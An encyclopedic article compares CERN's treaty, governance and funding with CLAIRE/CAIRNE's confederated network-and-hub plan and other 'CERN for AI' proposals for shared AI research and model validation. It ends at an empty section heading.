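# CLAIRE and CERN as models for shared AI research and validation centres

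## The idea of a CERN for AI

"CERN for AI" is a name for any proposal to set up a large, publicly funded AI laboratory shared by several countries. It refers to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Researchers, think tanks and heads of government have used the phrase since 2017, mostly in Europe, but they have meant different things by it. Some want computers that universities can borrow. Others want an institute for basic research, a laboratory that builds AI models to rival those of American companies, or a centre that studies whether such models are safe.

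### CERN and CLAIRE

Twelve European states founded CERN, formally the European Organization for Nuclear Research, in 1954. Many of their best scientists were leaving for the United States, and according to Chatham House, the research they wanted to do was beyond the means of any single country. Member states pay for the laboratory under a treaty, physicists from their universities come to work there, and the results are public. Experiments at its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, confirmed the existence of the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted decades earlier. Setting up CERN was slow. In *All sounds good except when you look*, an informal history of the founding, Seifert counts almost four and a half years from the first prominent proposal, in December 1949, to the convention's ratification by all twelve states.

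The best-known plan for an AI counterpart to CERN came from CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe. The researchers Holger Hoos of Leiden University, Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence launched it on 18 June 2018 with a vision document that carried 600 signatures. By CLAIRE's own account, they did most of the early work as volunteers. In January 2020 it became a non-profit association under Belgian law, and it has since changed its name to CAIRNE. The European Commission neither founded it nor runs it, and CAIRNE's leaders are among the Commission's sharper critics on this subject. People often mistake the association for an EU body or programme because it has an office in Brussels, takes part in EU research calls and counted ten members of the EU's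 expert group on AI among its supporters.

### How developers make and test a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the highest of its time. Making one takes data, skilled staff and a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, test or run AI models. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, software feeds it text, code and images, compares its predictions of what comes next with what actually does, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Training a frontier model this way occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then train it further on worked examples and on tasks whose results they can score. Throughout, staff choose the data, design the methods and run many smaller experiments, which also use chips.

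The largest AI training run of 2023 used about ten billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010, according to *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), a plan from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Better methods can reduce the number of chips needed. The plan cites a small OpenAI model that cost 100 to 200 times less than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and seemed to perform about as well, but adds that OpenAI had to build the big models before it could make the cheap one. Staff are scarce too, and leading companies were offering top researchers shares worth millions of dollars to change employer.

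Testers give a model questions and tasks and score its responses. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or giving useful help with a biological weapon, and try to talk the model past its safety rules, which is called jailbreaking. The same request can produce different answers, so a serious test needs many runs, and a clean result means only that the testers found no fault. Testers do not have to train a new model, but they need access to the existing one, preferably to more than the public product, such as a version without the usual safeguards. When someone other than the developer tests whether a system meets stated requirements, the work is called validation.

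Developers also do their own safety work, but in an AI race each developer gains by moving faster and so has reason to devote less to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) shows that this pressure arises because customers, capability research and safety research all compete for the same chips. Its reference case is a laboratory that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for serving customers. If such a laboratory doubles its safety share to 10 percent by taking chips from capability research, it has a tenth less compute for improving its models and loses ground to a rival that changes nothing. If it takes the chips from customers, it loses revenue. Both laboratories might prefer that both devote more to safety, but neither wants to do so first.

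When politicians and companies talk about an AI race, they mean a contest that Europe should enter, and they see a shared laboratory as a way to enter it. Eight European groups joined forces in Paris in December 2026 to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). People who worry about the race for safety reasons may instead want a shared laboratory to reduce the number of competitors.

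### How the phrase spread

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) traces the first public use of the idea to June 2017, when Gary Marcus, then a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, spoke at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations event in Geneva. Marcus thought that the field was much further from human-like intelligence than many believed, and that no existing way of organising research would get it there. TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017) reports that he pointed to nearby CERN as a model for "global collaboration; lots of people doing AI for the common good." An official of the World Food Programme asked who would pay. Kenny reported in *Panellists At UN* (2017) that the computer scientist Stuart Russell saw no need for immense spending on equipment, an answer that looks odd today, and that Marcus agreed.

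In July Marcus made the case at more length in a *New York Times* op-ed, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He used machine reading as his example. To understand a text, a computer has to split sentences into their parts, connect their content with other knowledge and infer what the writer left unsaid. Marcus thought each of these tasks would take a single university laboratory a lifetime. Companies had the means, he argued, but the pressure of quarterly reporting pushed them towards narrow problems like placing advertisements. He wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the results as a public good. OpenAI, which he described as the largest of the "open" efforts, had about 50 staff.

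That forecast has proved partly wrong. Companies did take on language, largely with the deep learning methods that Marcus considered insufficient, and their models now read and write at a level he thought was far off. His point about ownership has held up better, since a few firms own the strongest models.

A European version of the idea appeared on 24 April 2018, when a group of machine learning researchers published an open letter calling for ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. They modelled it on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which like CERN is an intergovernmental organisation. ELLIS (2018) proposed laboratories at the best academic sites in the partner countries, each with around €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget that would rise to €30 million over ten years. The signatories wrote that there was "no shortage of funding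 for AI research" and that the hard part was attracting outstanding people, whom American companies were constantly trying to hire. They therefore emphasised permanent posts, academic freedom and a joint European doctoral programme.

CLAIRE launched eight weeks later. Its founders wanted it to cover all of AI, whereas ELLIS concentrated on machine learning. They also wanted a central site, the Hub, for visiting researchers. CLAIRE's *A European Vision for AI* promises "Google-scale" and "CERN-like" infrastructure for the Hub. CLAIRE and ELLIS agreed to endorse each other's proposals. In a survey of European AI policy, Stix (2021) listed Marcus's call, ELLIS and CLAIRE together as proposals for a pan-European laboratory, although Marcus had asked for a global one.

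CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, a list of publications that the association connects with the idea, includes India's national AI strategy of June 2018 and a Politico article of June 2023 on the British prime minister Rishi Sunak's ambitions in AI. It also includes a letter to the *Financial Times* from the same month warning that talk of a CERN for AI was "just rhetoric". Marcus wrote in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI* in October 2023 that safety as such had not been his subject in 2017, but that he now backed a CERN for AI safety.

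The most powerful politician to adopt the phrase is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In political guidelines that *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (Center for Future Generations, 2024) dates to 18 July 2024, she proposed a European AI research council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". At a summit in Paris in February 2025, she said that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", although the idea was by then nearly eight years old. Hoos and Irgens, now chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE's board, accused the Commission of playing with words, because they saw nothing in its computing centres or research calls that resembled CERN.

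### Four meanings

The dispute over a "CERN for AI" is partly about who owns a popular label, but the label does cover different kinds of institution. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, cites a count by the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, which found 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects using the name in four distinct senses. Sorted by the work their staff would do, the proposals describe a shared computing facility, a basic research institute, a frontier laboratory or a safety centre. Many plans combine two or more of these, which causes problems when an argument for one part is used to justify the rest.

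A shared computing facility owns chips and lets outside researchers or companies use them. Pierre Baldi of the University of California, Irvine, argues that academic researchers need one. Some colleagues have suggested that small groups of elite universities share computer centres with budgets of 10 to 100 million dollars, but Baldi considers that too little by a factor of at least a hundred. He cites the Large Hadron Collider and the James Webb Space Telescope as proof that scientists can organise something bigger. The EU's planned AI gigafactories, very large computing centres with EU and national funding, are also shared facilities. The EU invited bids for seven of them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Machine time solves the problem of a university group that cannot get ten thousand chips for a month. The group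 does not need a new institute to employ its members, and its difficulty gives governments no reason to build a model of their own. Machine time also does not favour safety in particular, since a start-up could use its share to catch up with OpenAI.

The usual argument for a basic research institute is that some questions are too broad for one university and too unprofitable for a company. ELLIS adds the loss of talent. If good researchers leave Europe because the posts are poor, the remedy is better posts, not chips without staff to use them. Hardware was even less central in 2017, when Russell and Marcus could imagine the whole institution without much equipment; modern experiments need far more. A basic research institute also differs from a frontier laboratory in its openness. Marcus and the ELLIS signatories wanted results that everyone could read, whereas Juijn and colleagues want transparency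 only where it is responsible and several levels of security elsewhere.

Juijn and colleagues propose a frontier laboratory, with €30–35 billion over three years for compute alone. They argue that competing in large general-purpose models costs more than any single European government or company can pay, and that Europe should not depend on models from abroad. The wish to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers also motivates the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven states and the Commission announced on 2 December 2026. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. That is about a thirtieth of what Juijn and colleagues asked for, although the comparison is rough because EFAI will also use public computing capacity, according to Élysée's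 *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Dependence on foreign suppliers is a reason to own a model, but not to set up a body that tests other developers' models.

There is also a safety argument for a frontier laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the possibility that each additional frontier developer brings large safety and security risks, in which case it may be more efficient to concentrate development in one international institution. The paper also records an objection, that several laboratories making separate bets on safety might learn faster and share some of what they find. Even if the objection fails, the argument supports only a laboratory that replaces others. Future of Life Institute (2024) described one of this kind, a single facility for all frontier training runs, alongside an agency whose rules a country must accept before it can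 import large numbers of chips. A European laboratory that joined the existing ones would add another developer, so the argument would count against it.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a safety centre, the "AI Safety Project", modelled on CERN and the international fusion experiment ITER. It would have its own compute and engineers and would study leading developers' models under agreements with them. Marcus gave a reason for something similar in 2023, when he observed that nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to facts or withstand jailbreaking, and that the companies' separate efforts had not yielded much. Existing models have these faults, so a centre can work on them without building another model. Juijn and colleagues, however, want their laboratory to build models, because they regard reliable frontier AI as an unsolved scientific problem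 that Europe cannot leave to foreign, profit-driven companies.

The cost of a safety centre depends heavily on whether the leading developers let outsiders study their models closely. If they do, the centre can do most of its work at a small fraction of a frontier laboratory's cost. If they refuse, it may have to train large models itself, which would bring its cost closer to that of a frontier laboratory. Even then, combining the two would suit validation poorly, because a laboratory promoting its own model has a stake in how its rivals' models score.

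## How CERN works and which of its features fit AI

CERN is a treaty organisation, which means that states created it by agreement and that it has its own legal personality and budget. Its rules are in the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which has twenty articles and a financial protocol. Most of the articles deal with votes, money and staff, and an AI laboratory could adopt them almost word for word, but the few that deal with research would be harder to adapt.

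### The treaty and the Council

Article II limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" on high-energy particles, along with closely related work. It bars CERN from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The founders signed these terms eight years after Hiroshima, when many people would have taken "nuclear research" to mean bombs or reactors. Article III lets members withhold information if they believe sharing it would harm their security.

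CERN has two organs, a Council, in which the member states make decisions, and a Director-General with a staff. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, each member sends two delegates, one from its government's administration and one to represent national scientific interests. This pairing is a custom. The Convention and CERN's *Council rules of procedure* allow each state up to two delegates and set no qualifications for them. The two delegates share a single vote, so a scientist who disagrees with the ministry can object but cannot vote separately.

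Most Council decisions need a simple majority of the states voting, and the budget needs two-thirds of them. Two-thirds of all members must agree before the Council can appoint a Director-General or start a new programme. Admitting a new member takes a unanimous vote, and changing the Convention itself takes written acceptance from every member. In practice the Council seeks near-unanimity whatever the formal rule. A state that falls about two years behind with its payments loses its vote, unless two-thirds of the members accept that the cause was beyond its control.

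The Director-General, currently Mark Thomson, runs the laboratory, usually for a five-year term, and attends Council meetings without a vote. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from a government. A Scientific Policy Committee judges the merit of the experiments that physicists propose. The committee chooses its new members for their scientific standing, whatever their nationality, and the Council appoints them. Some come from non-member countries.

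### What members pay

CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members, the newest of which is Slovenia, which joined in 2025. The Council sets each member's contribution in proportion to its average net national income over the latest three years with available statistics.

Suppose an AI laboratory adopted this rule. If its members had a combined income of €10 trillion and one of them had €2 trillion, or 20 percent, that state would pay €2 billion of a €10 billion annual budget. The Council may also cap the largest shares. With a cap of 15 percent, the same state would pay €1.5 billion, and the others would have to cover the €500 million difference. A state with 4 percent of the combined income would then pay €425 million instead of €400 million.

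The table applies six members' shares from CERN's 2026 contribution scale to a budget of €10 billion, about what Juijn and colleagues' plan would spend on compute each year. Germany is close to the state in the example.

| Member | Share of contributions | Payment to CERN in 2026 | Same share of €10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.44% | CHF 251.9 million | €2.04 billion |
| United Kingdom | 15.07% | CHF 185.7 million | €1.51 billion |
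| France | 12.96% | CHF 159.7 million | €1.30 billion |
| Italy | 9.64% | CHF 118.8 million | €964 million |
| Poland | 3.31% | CHF 40.8 million | €331 million |
| Estonia | 0.17% | CHF 2.1 million | €17 million |

Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia but has the same single vote. The four largest payers provide 58 percent of the contributions and have 4 of the 25 votes. The Finance Committee, where officials from national administrations examine the budget, gives them a partial safeguard. According to the cover sheet of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the committee's recommendation on that report needs the support of a majority of the states voting and of states that pay at least 51 percent of all contributions. The four can therefore block a recommendation if they act together. Germany has accepted this arrangement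 while paying about CHF 250 million a year, but at €2 billion its finance ministry would probably ask for more control.

Members also watch how much of their money comes back as contracts. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* defines each state's return coefficient as its share of supply contracts divided by its share of the budget. A state with a coefficient below 1 counts as "poorly balanced". Goods count towards the country where a firm makes or finishes them. An AI laboratory would spend much of its budget on chips that American companies design and Asian factories make, so few of its members could expect a good coefficient.

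In 2025 CERN had revenue of CHF 1,438 million, 85 percent of it from member states, and spent CHF 1,398 million. Infrastructure and services took CHF 593 million, more than the scientific programmes at CHF 479 million. CERN also carries debts from year to year, and it ended 2025 with an accumulated deficit of CHF 220 million after a payment to its pension fund.

The system can absorb small shocks. When Ukraine, an associate member, asked for relief from its 2026 contribution of about CHF 1 million, the Council agreed and the full members covered it in proportion to their shares (CERN, 2026). A large payer's departure would be harder to absorb. Under Article XII, no state could leave in the first seven years, and after that a state that gives notice pays for the rest of that year and all of the next. If the 20 percent state in the example left, once that period ended the others would each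 have to pay a quarter more to keep the budget at €10 billion, or the laboratory would have to cut its spending by a fifth.

### The site and its visitors

CERN's laboratory straddles the border between France and Switzerland. Its Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets, first ran on 10 September 2008, and CERN still lists it as the latest addition to its accelerators. Beams of particles collide at four points on the ring, and a detector at each point records the results. A university could not buy part of such a ring and do a proportional share of the physics with it.

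CERN's *Our People* still uses figures from 2017, when CERN had about 2,500 staff and more than 12,200 visiting scientists from institutes in over 70 countries. The staff design, build and run the equipment that the visitors use. The visitors remain attached to a home institution, according to slides on governance from CERN (2017). Among young researchers, CERN hosted 1,235 graduates and fellows in 2025, and 3,677 doctoral students were taking part in its experiments at the end of that year.

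### What CAIRNE thinks made CERN succeed

Hoos and Irgens of CAIRNE have identified six attributes from CERN's history that they want an AI laboratory to copy. They call the CERN model "a proven blueprint for ambitious scientific collaboration". They published the six attributes in a viewpoint article based on a December 2025 CAIRNE report, according to *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from CESAER, an association of technical universities.

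CERN's success alone is weak evidence that its model would work elsewhere. Chatham House offers some support for the model, noting that the founders of European organisations in molecular biology and astronomy openly copied it, but also warns that big science projects often run late and over budget. The fusion experiment ITER also has a treaty, public money and a single site, but it is many years behind schedule. Wright's *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, a course project on AI governance, warns that the parallel may give people a false sense that they know how to build such an organisation. Each of CERN's features therefore needs to be tested separately for its fit with AI.

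Hoos and Irgens begin with CERN's treaty, which they think gives it political legitimacy and financial stability. This feature fits AI well, because any laboratory that several states have to trust benefits from legal personality and a staff that answers to no single government. But treaties are hard to correct. If governments had drafted one in 2017, when Marcus and Russell saw no need for much equipment, they would have founded the wrong kind of laboratory, and every member would have had to accept the correction in writing. An AI convention would also need a broader purpose than the one in CERN's Article II, so members would be less sure what they were paying for.

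Hoos and Irgens also list independence, by which they mean freedom from direct control by industry, any one nation or a body such as the Commission. They write that CERN takes only public money to protect its decisions from private interests, but CERN can also take private money. Its Convention lets a Director-General accept gifts if the conditions do not conflict with CERN's purposes, and in December 2025 CERN announced that private donors had pledged €860 million towards its next collider, a first for one of its flagship projects. The donors include a fund of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a foundation supported by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, according to Gizmodo's *Tech Billionaires Pledge $1 Billion to CERN for Future Circular Collider*. CERN can take such money at little risk because particle physics is not Google's business, but a laboratory that tested Google's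 models or built a competitor to them would face a greater risk. Independence therefore matters more for an AI laboratory than for CERN, and would be harder to keep.

The same difficulty affects the Council, which Hoos and Irgens praise for balancing scientific ambition and political reality. Particle physicists work mostly for universities and public institutes, so a government can easily find someone to represent them. Many leading AI researchers work for companies or own shares in them, so a strict rule on conflicts of interest would exclude some of the people who know most about frontier models. Chatham House raises a different concern, that AI safety is as much about values and effects on society as about technical performance. A Council of officials and computer scientists would not automatically include anyone with expertise in values or social effects.

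Researchers probably envy CERN's stable long-term funding most. Hoos and Irgens attribute it to the treaty, but the treaty settles only how members divide the costs. The Council still has to adopt a budget every year, and members can leave. Yugoslavia left in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983. CERN survived both departures, which suggests that a broad membership protects it at least as well as the treaty does. For AI, steady funding would help most with hiring. A laboratory that can promise a post for ten years can recruit someone for slow work on safety or theory, even if a company offers a higher salary. Steady funding helps less with computing, because a laboratory's needs can change within a year.

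Hoos and Irgens also value the way scientists come to CERN for a while and then take what they have learned back to their universities, research groups and companies. A basic research institute for AI or a shared computing facility could copy this directly. A frontier laboratory would have more trouble, because its visitors would learn methods that are very valuable to competitors. It would have to decide how much to show people who will be working elsewhere in six months, a choice CERN rarely faces.

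### One collider, many chips

The remaining attribute is concentration in one place. Hoos and Irgens think this creates the critical mass of talent, money and infrastructure that hard problems need. Scientists have disagreed about this for years. When the Commission proposed a "lighthouse centre" for AI in February 2020, some researchers doubted that a single organisation could tackle all the challenges, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020).

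Stefaan Verhulst, who studies data governance, is among the critics. He shares the fear that a few technology companies will dominate the field, but argues in *Toward a Polycentric or Distributed Approach to Artificial Intelligence & Science* for spreading the work over several centres. In a LinkedIn post shared by the user osimod, he described CERN as "in many ways, a product of another era", with its research in one location under one governance structure.

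The equipment gives this criticism some force. States share a collider because they cannot divide it, but they can buy thousands of chips and put them in ten countries. Chips also age faster. The Large Hadron Collider is 18 years old and about to get a major upgrade, while an AI chip falls well behind the newest models in a few years. A laboratory that owned €10 billion worth of chips and replaced them every four years would have to spend €2.5 billion a year just to keep what it had. CERN also requires states that join late to make a special payment towards equipment that the others have already bought. This is fair for a tunnel that will last for decades, but a country that joined an AI laboratory in its fifth year would be paying for chips that the laboratory had already replaced.

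Defenders of a central site answer that divided computing power is too weak. *EU needs a CERN moment*, an opinion piece from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues that the best AI chips cost more than any single European company or country can afford, and that EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, has been too small to produce competitive AI. Large models are also trained on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections between them leave expensive hardware idle. This justifies one or a few very large computing sites, but researchers don't have to live nearby, because they can send their jobs over a network.

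CERN is less concentrated than the argument implies. Its collider is in one place, but a worldwide computing grid stores and processes the data, and in 2025 the grid moved an average of more than 70 gigabytes per second. CFG's *Raise the bar submission*, written for a Commission consultation, also recommends a balance between centralised and decentralised work. The case for a central AI site therefore has to rest mainly on what people gain from working in the same building. Hoos and Irgens may well be right about those gains, but they are a weaker reason for a central site than physicists' need for a 27-kilometre ring.

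### Competing with companies

Discoveries like the Higgs boson have no commercial market, so CERN's rivals are other public laboratories. These laboratories publish their work, so one that falls behind can read how the leader did it. In AI, the leaders are companies that keep much of their method secret and spend far more than CERN. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* (2025) mentions that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, roughly fifty times CERN's yearly revenue.

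A new public laboratory that builds models would stay two or three generations behind unless the leading developers paused, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. Chatham House sees problems even for a laboratory that only studies safety. Such a laboratory would depend on companies for information about the most capable systems and would often get it late. Some researchers would not want to work away from the newest models, and those who joined would no longer be inside the companies, where they might notice a danger early. The companies could also gain influence over a laboratory that needed their help.

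CFG warned against defeatism in early 2025, arguing that the field had just entered a new paradigm with openings for newcomers. Nearly two years later, no public laboratory has caught up with the leading companies. The argument may still hold if methods change again, but a government cannot base its budget on that possibility.

A shared centre might instead include the companies. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes a growing coalition of companies and countries that would merge their work into one civilian project, with a large enough lead to take its time over safety. This would remove the problem of commercial rivals, but the project would be much less like CERN, where only states have votes. The CERN Convention offers no guidance on dividing votes between companies and countries. Brundage admits that the idea has a low "policy readiness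 level" and that it most needs a detailed plan that suits the interests of companies and governments.

On 15 October 2026 CERN announced that it had signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to develop a "Large Physics Model", which they would train on billions of simulated particle collisions. CERN stores about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of collider data and has decades of experience with large computing systems, but it still went to a company to train a large model. This is a small piece of evidence, but it suggests that the skill to train such models is now mostly in industry. It does not prove that a public laboratory could never do such work alone, because the model is specialised and the agreement is only a statement of intent.

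CERN is a better model for work that companies have little reason to fund. Chatham House's examples include benchmarks that measure how robust a model is, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful biases. As with the results of particle physics, everyone can use these once they exist, so each company would rather let someone else pay. A laboratory that made them would not have to outcompete Microsoft, though it would still need access to Microsoft's models.

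### Decades and months

CERN plans far ahead. In March 2025 it finished a feasibility study for its next machine, the Future Circular Collider. MIT's *First time ever CERN's flagship receives major donation* (2025) gives 2028 as the approximate date for a formal decision on construction, and the first phase would not be complete until the 2040s. The machine would need a tunnel of about 91 kilometres and cost about CHF 15 billion. CERN says in a brochure that most of this would come from its regular budget and the rest from outside. AI developers, by contrast, replace their best models within months, so a plan for an AI laboratory in the 2040s would be guesswork.

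Part of this difference comes from the equipment. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on the Large Hadron Collider over a decade, according to Chatham House, which notes that an AI laboratory could grow faster because it can add chips and servers incrementally. An AI laboratory also doesn't need a tunnel, though its buildings and power connections still take time.

Slow decisions would be harder to avoid. Under CERN's financial protocol, the Director-General submits budget estimates for the following year by 1 September. An idea that came up in October 2027 and needed new money would normally have to wait for the 2029 budget, and in AI a competitor might have tried it and dropped it by then. The Council can ask for a supplementary budget, and the Finance Committee can allow transfers between headings, but both need further approval.

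CFG, which supports a CERN for AI, accepts this criticism. It says the laboratory's research structure "cannot be a copy-paste" and recommends borrowing from ARPA, the American defence research agency, where programme managers can start and stop projects on their own judgement. The laboratory would then have a treaty and funding like CERN's but organise its research differently. That seems workable, since even at CERN the Council approves the programme and leaves daily management to the Director-General. However, member states would have less control over how their money is spent. A government paying €2 billion a year may object if a programme manager cancels the project it joined for.

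### Publishing the results

CERN's duty to publish carries little risk because its results are hard to misuse. A measurement of the Higgs boson does not help anyone build a weapon. The founders ensured this by limiting CERN to high-energy particle research and keeping it away from military work. AI researchers cannot separate the harmless part of their subject as easily. A model that finds software flaws for the owner to repair can also find them for an attacker. A literal copy of Article II might even oblige a laboratory to release its trained models, which nobody can recall once others have downloaded them.

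The ban on military work has a similar gap. A treaty can forbid an AI laboratory to accept work from armed forces, but armies could still use what it publishes. The ban and the requirement to publish support each other at CERN, but they would conflict at a frontier AI laboratory, and its members would have to decide which they cared about more.

Supporters, including Juijn and colleagues, have mostly given up on full openness. Brundage goes further and would have the project build secure chips and data centres before it pooled any knowledge of how to make models more capable. He argues that the numbers that make up a trained model must stay secret, because anyone who copies them has the model. But the organisation should be open about who can change the model's behaviour and who has access to it, since outsiders would see a secretive project as an attempt to win the race.

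Chatham House points out that a laboratory that tests other developers' models may need copies of them, and each copy increases the risk of theft. Some safety research, such as work on how models function internally, may be possible with older models, and a laboratory could publish most of that research without much risk.

Brundage also wants to test a system in which staff know only parts of the method, so that one leak does not reveal all of it. CERN has never had to work like this, and physicists who are used to open seminars would probably dislike it. Brundage doubts whether the system can succeed. If too few people see the whole project, outsiders may have no good reason to trust it. The project might then have to share its methods with more of its staff and rely on having more chips than anyone else.

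## CLAIRE's plan: a network, centres of excellence and a hub

CLAIRE's founders wanted an institution as large and famous as CERN, but with a different structure. Under their 2018 plan, most of the research would stay in existing laboratories across Europe. The central site, the Hub, would have very large computers but no permanent scientists.

### From petition to association

According to CLAIRE, events in April 2018 helped prompt the plan. On 10 April, 25 European countries signed a letter of intent to cooperate more on AI. The ELLIS letter followed two weeks later, and the Commission published a preliminary AI strategy the day after that. The three founders, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, had their vision document ready by 18 June. Its 600 signatories were senior researchers and other prominent people in the field, but after the launch anyone could sign online. In its *FAQ*, CLAIRE invited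 people without AI expertise and people outside Europe to sign, and asked experts to identify themselves.

The number of CLAIRE's supporters is hard to interpret. In 2018 the German science news service idw reported more than 2,000 endorsements, including more than 1,100 from experts on AI. Five years later, in a statement called *AI made in Europe*, CLAIRE wrote that "over 2100 AI experts" had supported its vision within ninety days. CLAIRE seems to have counted all the signatories as experts.

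Membership of the research network is a better measure, because a group has to apply and has to publish research regularly. Nine months after the launch, the network had over 250 groups and institutes with 7,500 experts and support staff, according to Leiden University's *Major steps towards realising a bold vision for European Excellence in AI* (2019). It has since grown to over 500 groups with 27,000 employees in 39 countries. Nine European governments, the European Space Agency and more than 30 scientific associations have also sent letters of support. These figures show that the idea is popular, though a government can send a letter of support without committing any money.

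In January 2020, CLAIRE became an international non-profit association under Belgian law (AISBL). Now called CAIRNE, it represents its members, organises cooperation between them and campaigns for a laboratory, but does not run one.

The association changed its acronym from CLAIRE to CAIRNE for legal reasons unrelated to its plan. According to CAIRNE's home page, someone else had a trademark on "CLAIRE", and after a legal challenge the association's lawyers advised it to choose another acronym. L3S, a German research centre and member, dates the change to 1 October 2024. The association pronounces the new name "kern", which is also the German and Dutch word for a core or nucleus. Its full legal name did not change.

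### The three tiers

CLAIRE set out its design in an undated summary, *CLAIRE in a Nutshell*. The broadest tier is a network of existing and new laboratories whose researchers would agree on the most important open questions, compare ways of tackling them and run joint projects under leading scientists. The researchers would keep their jobs at their own universities and institutes.

CLAIRE would choose some of these laboratories, spread across Europe, as Centres of Excellence. Each centre would continue its own research and serve as a meeting point for members in its region, giving small groups in countries without a leading institute a strong partner nearby. The centres' best scientists and students would receive second appointments and spend part of their time at the Hub or another centre.

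The Hub would provide what individual laboratories cannot afford. Besides the "Google-scale" computers, CLAIRE wanted it to have robotics laboratories and test facilities for self-driving transport, agriculture and automated scientific experiments. Programmers and specialists in hardware and interfaces would help visitors, and researchers anywhere in Europe could use the Hub's datasets. The Hub would also coordinate the largest projects and combine their parts.

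Scientists of all ranks would come to the Hub for limited periods. CLAIRE did not want an "elitist AI institute", and it feared that permanent posts would draw the best people away from the network. Visitors would share knowledge from their own laboratories and take home what they learned.

Suppose groups in Portugal, Poland and Sweden want to build a robot that can pick soft fruit without bruising it. They would first discuss with others in the network which parts of the problem are unsolved, then divide the work. The Portuguese group might teach the robot to recognise ripe fruit, the Polish group might work on its grip, and the Swedish group might plan its movements. A Centre of Excellence in each region would find further partners and train students. All three groups could use the Hub's computers and storage remotely.

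Once the parts worked separately, a few people from each group would move to the Hub for perhaps a year. The Hub's programmers would help them combine the parts, and they would train the whole system on the Hub's computers and try it out in its agricultural test facility. After they went home, their data would stay in the Hub's collection, other laboratories could build on the results, and a company might turn the robot into a product.

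The arrangement is weakest after the visitors leave. Some of the robot's faults will only show up in its second season, and by then the people who understand it best will be back in three different countries. The Hub's programmers could keep the software running but would probably struggle to improve its methods.

The plan was also expensive by the standards of academic AI. CLAIRE expected to need about ten times the total funding of a FET Flagship, "in the same ballpark as CERN", for at least ten years. FET Flagships, the EU's largest research projects, were each planned at around €1 billion over a decade, so CLAIRE was asking for roughly €10 billion, or €1 billion a year. The money would come from the EU, national governments and industry.

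That is close to CERN's annual budget, but CLAIRE would have had to divide it between the Hub, the centres, the network's laboratories, fellowships, joint projects, training and prizes. Google's parent company spent about $25 billion on buildings and equipment in 2018. The Hub could not realistically have afforded to be "Google-scale", even if every government had agreed to pay.

### A confederation compared with CERN

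John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, writes in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) that visiting researchers conduct most of CERN's projects. Many build parts of a detector at their home universities and then assemble them at CERN, much as the fruit-picking groups would at the Hub.

The main differences between CERN and CLAIRE are in permanent staff and central authority. CERN has permanent staff who know its machines thoroughly, and its Council can commit all the members to a single next step. CLAIRE's Hub would have support staff but no scientists of its own, and CLAIRE could not order an independent university to drop a project.

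A confederation has advantages that matter more in AI than in particle physics. Good AI researchers are scarce, and a university that sends one to the Hub for a year gets them back. Small countries benefit early, because their laboratories can join before anyone has built anything. A confederation can also pursue several methods at once, which is useful when nobody knows which will succeed. In its *FAQ*, CLAIRE predicted that the next big advance would come from combining machine learning with automated reasoning, the kind of strict logical inference that engineers use to check chip designs. The language models of the following years came almost entirely from machine learning. A central laboratory that had spent its whole budget on that combination would have missed them, but some members of a network of several hundred groups would have been working on the right method.

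But it would not have had them working together at sufficient scale. Training a large model takes a team that stays together for a long time, because the team has to find out why one attempt failed before it starts the next, and it writes down only part of what it learns. If a third of its members go home every few months, the others spend much of their time teaching newcomers. For a frontier laboratory, this drawback of a rotating staff adds to the risk that visitors take valuable methods to competitors.

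When Irgens and Hoos praise CERN's returning visitors, they cite the World Wide Web as a benefit beyond physics. The web is a poor example of what visitors achieve, because Tim Berners-Lee had already worked at CERN for about five years when he proposed it in 1989. He was a software specialist, so CLAIRE's Hub might have employed someone like him among its support staff. Still, his case suggests that some good ideas come from people who stay long enough to notice what their colleagues need.

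### The statement and the moonshot of 2023

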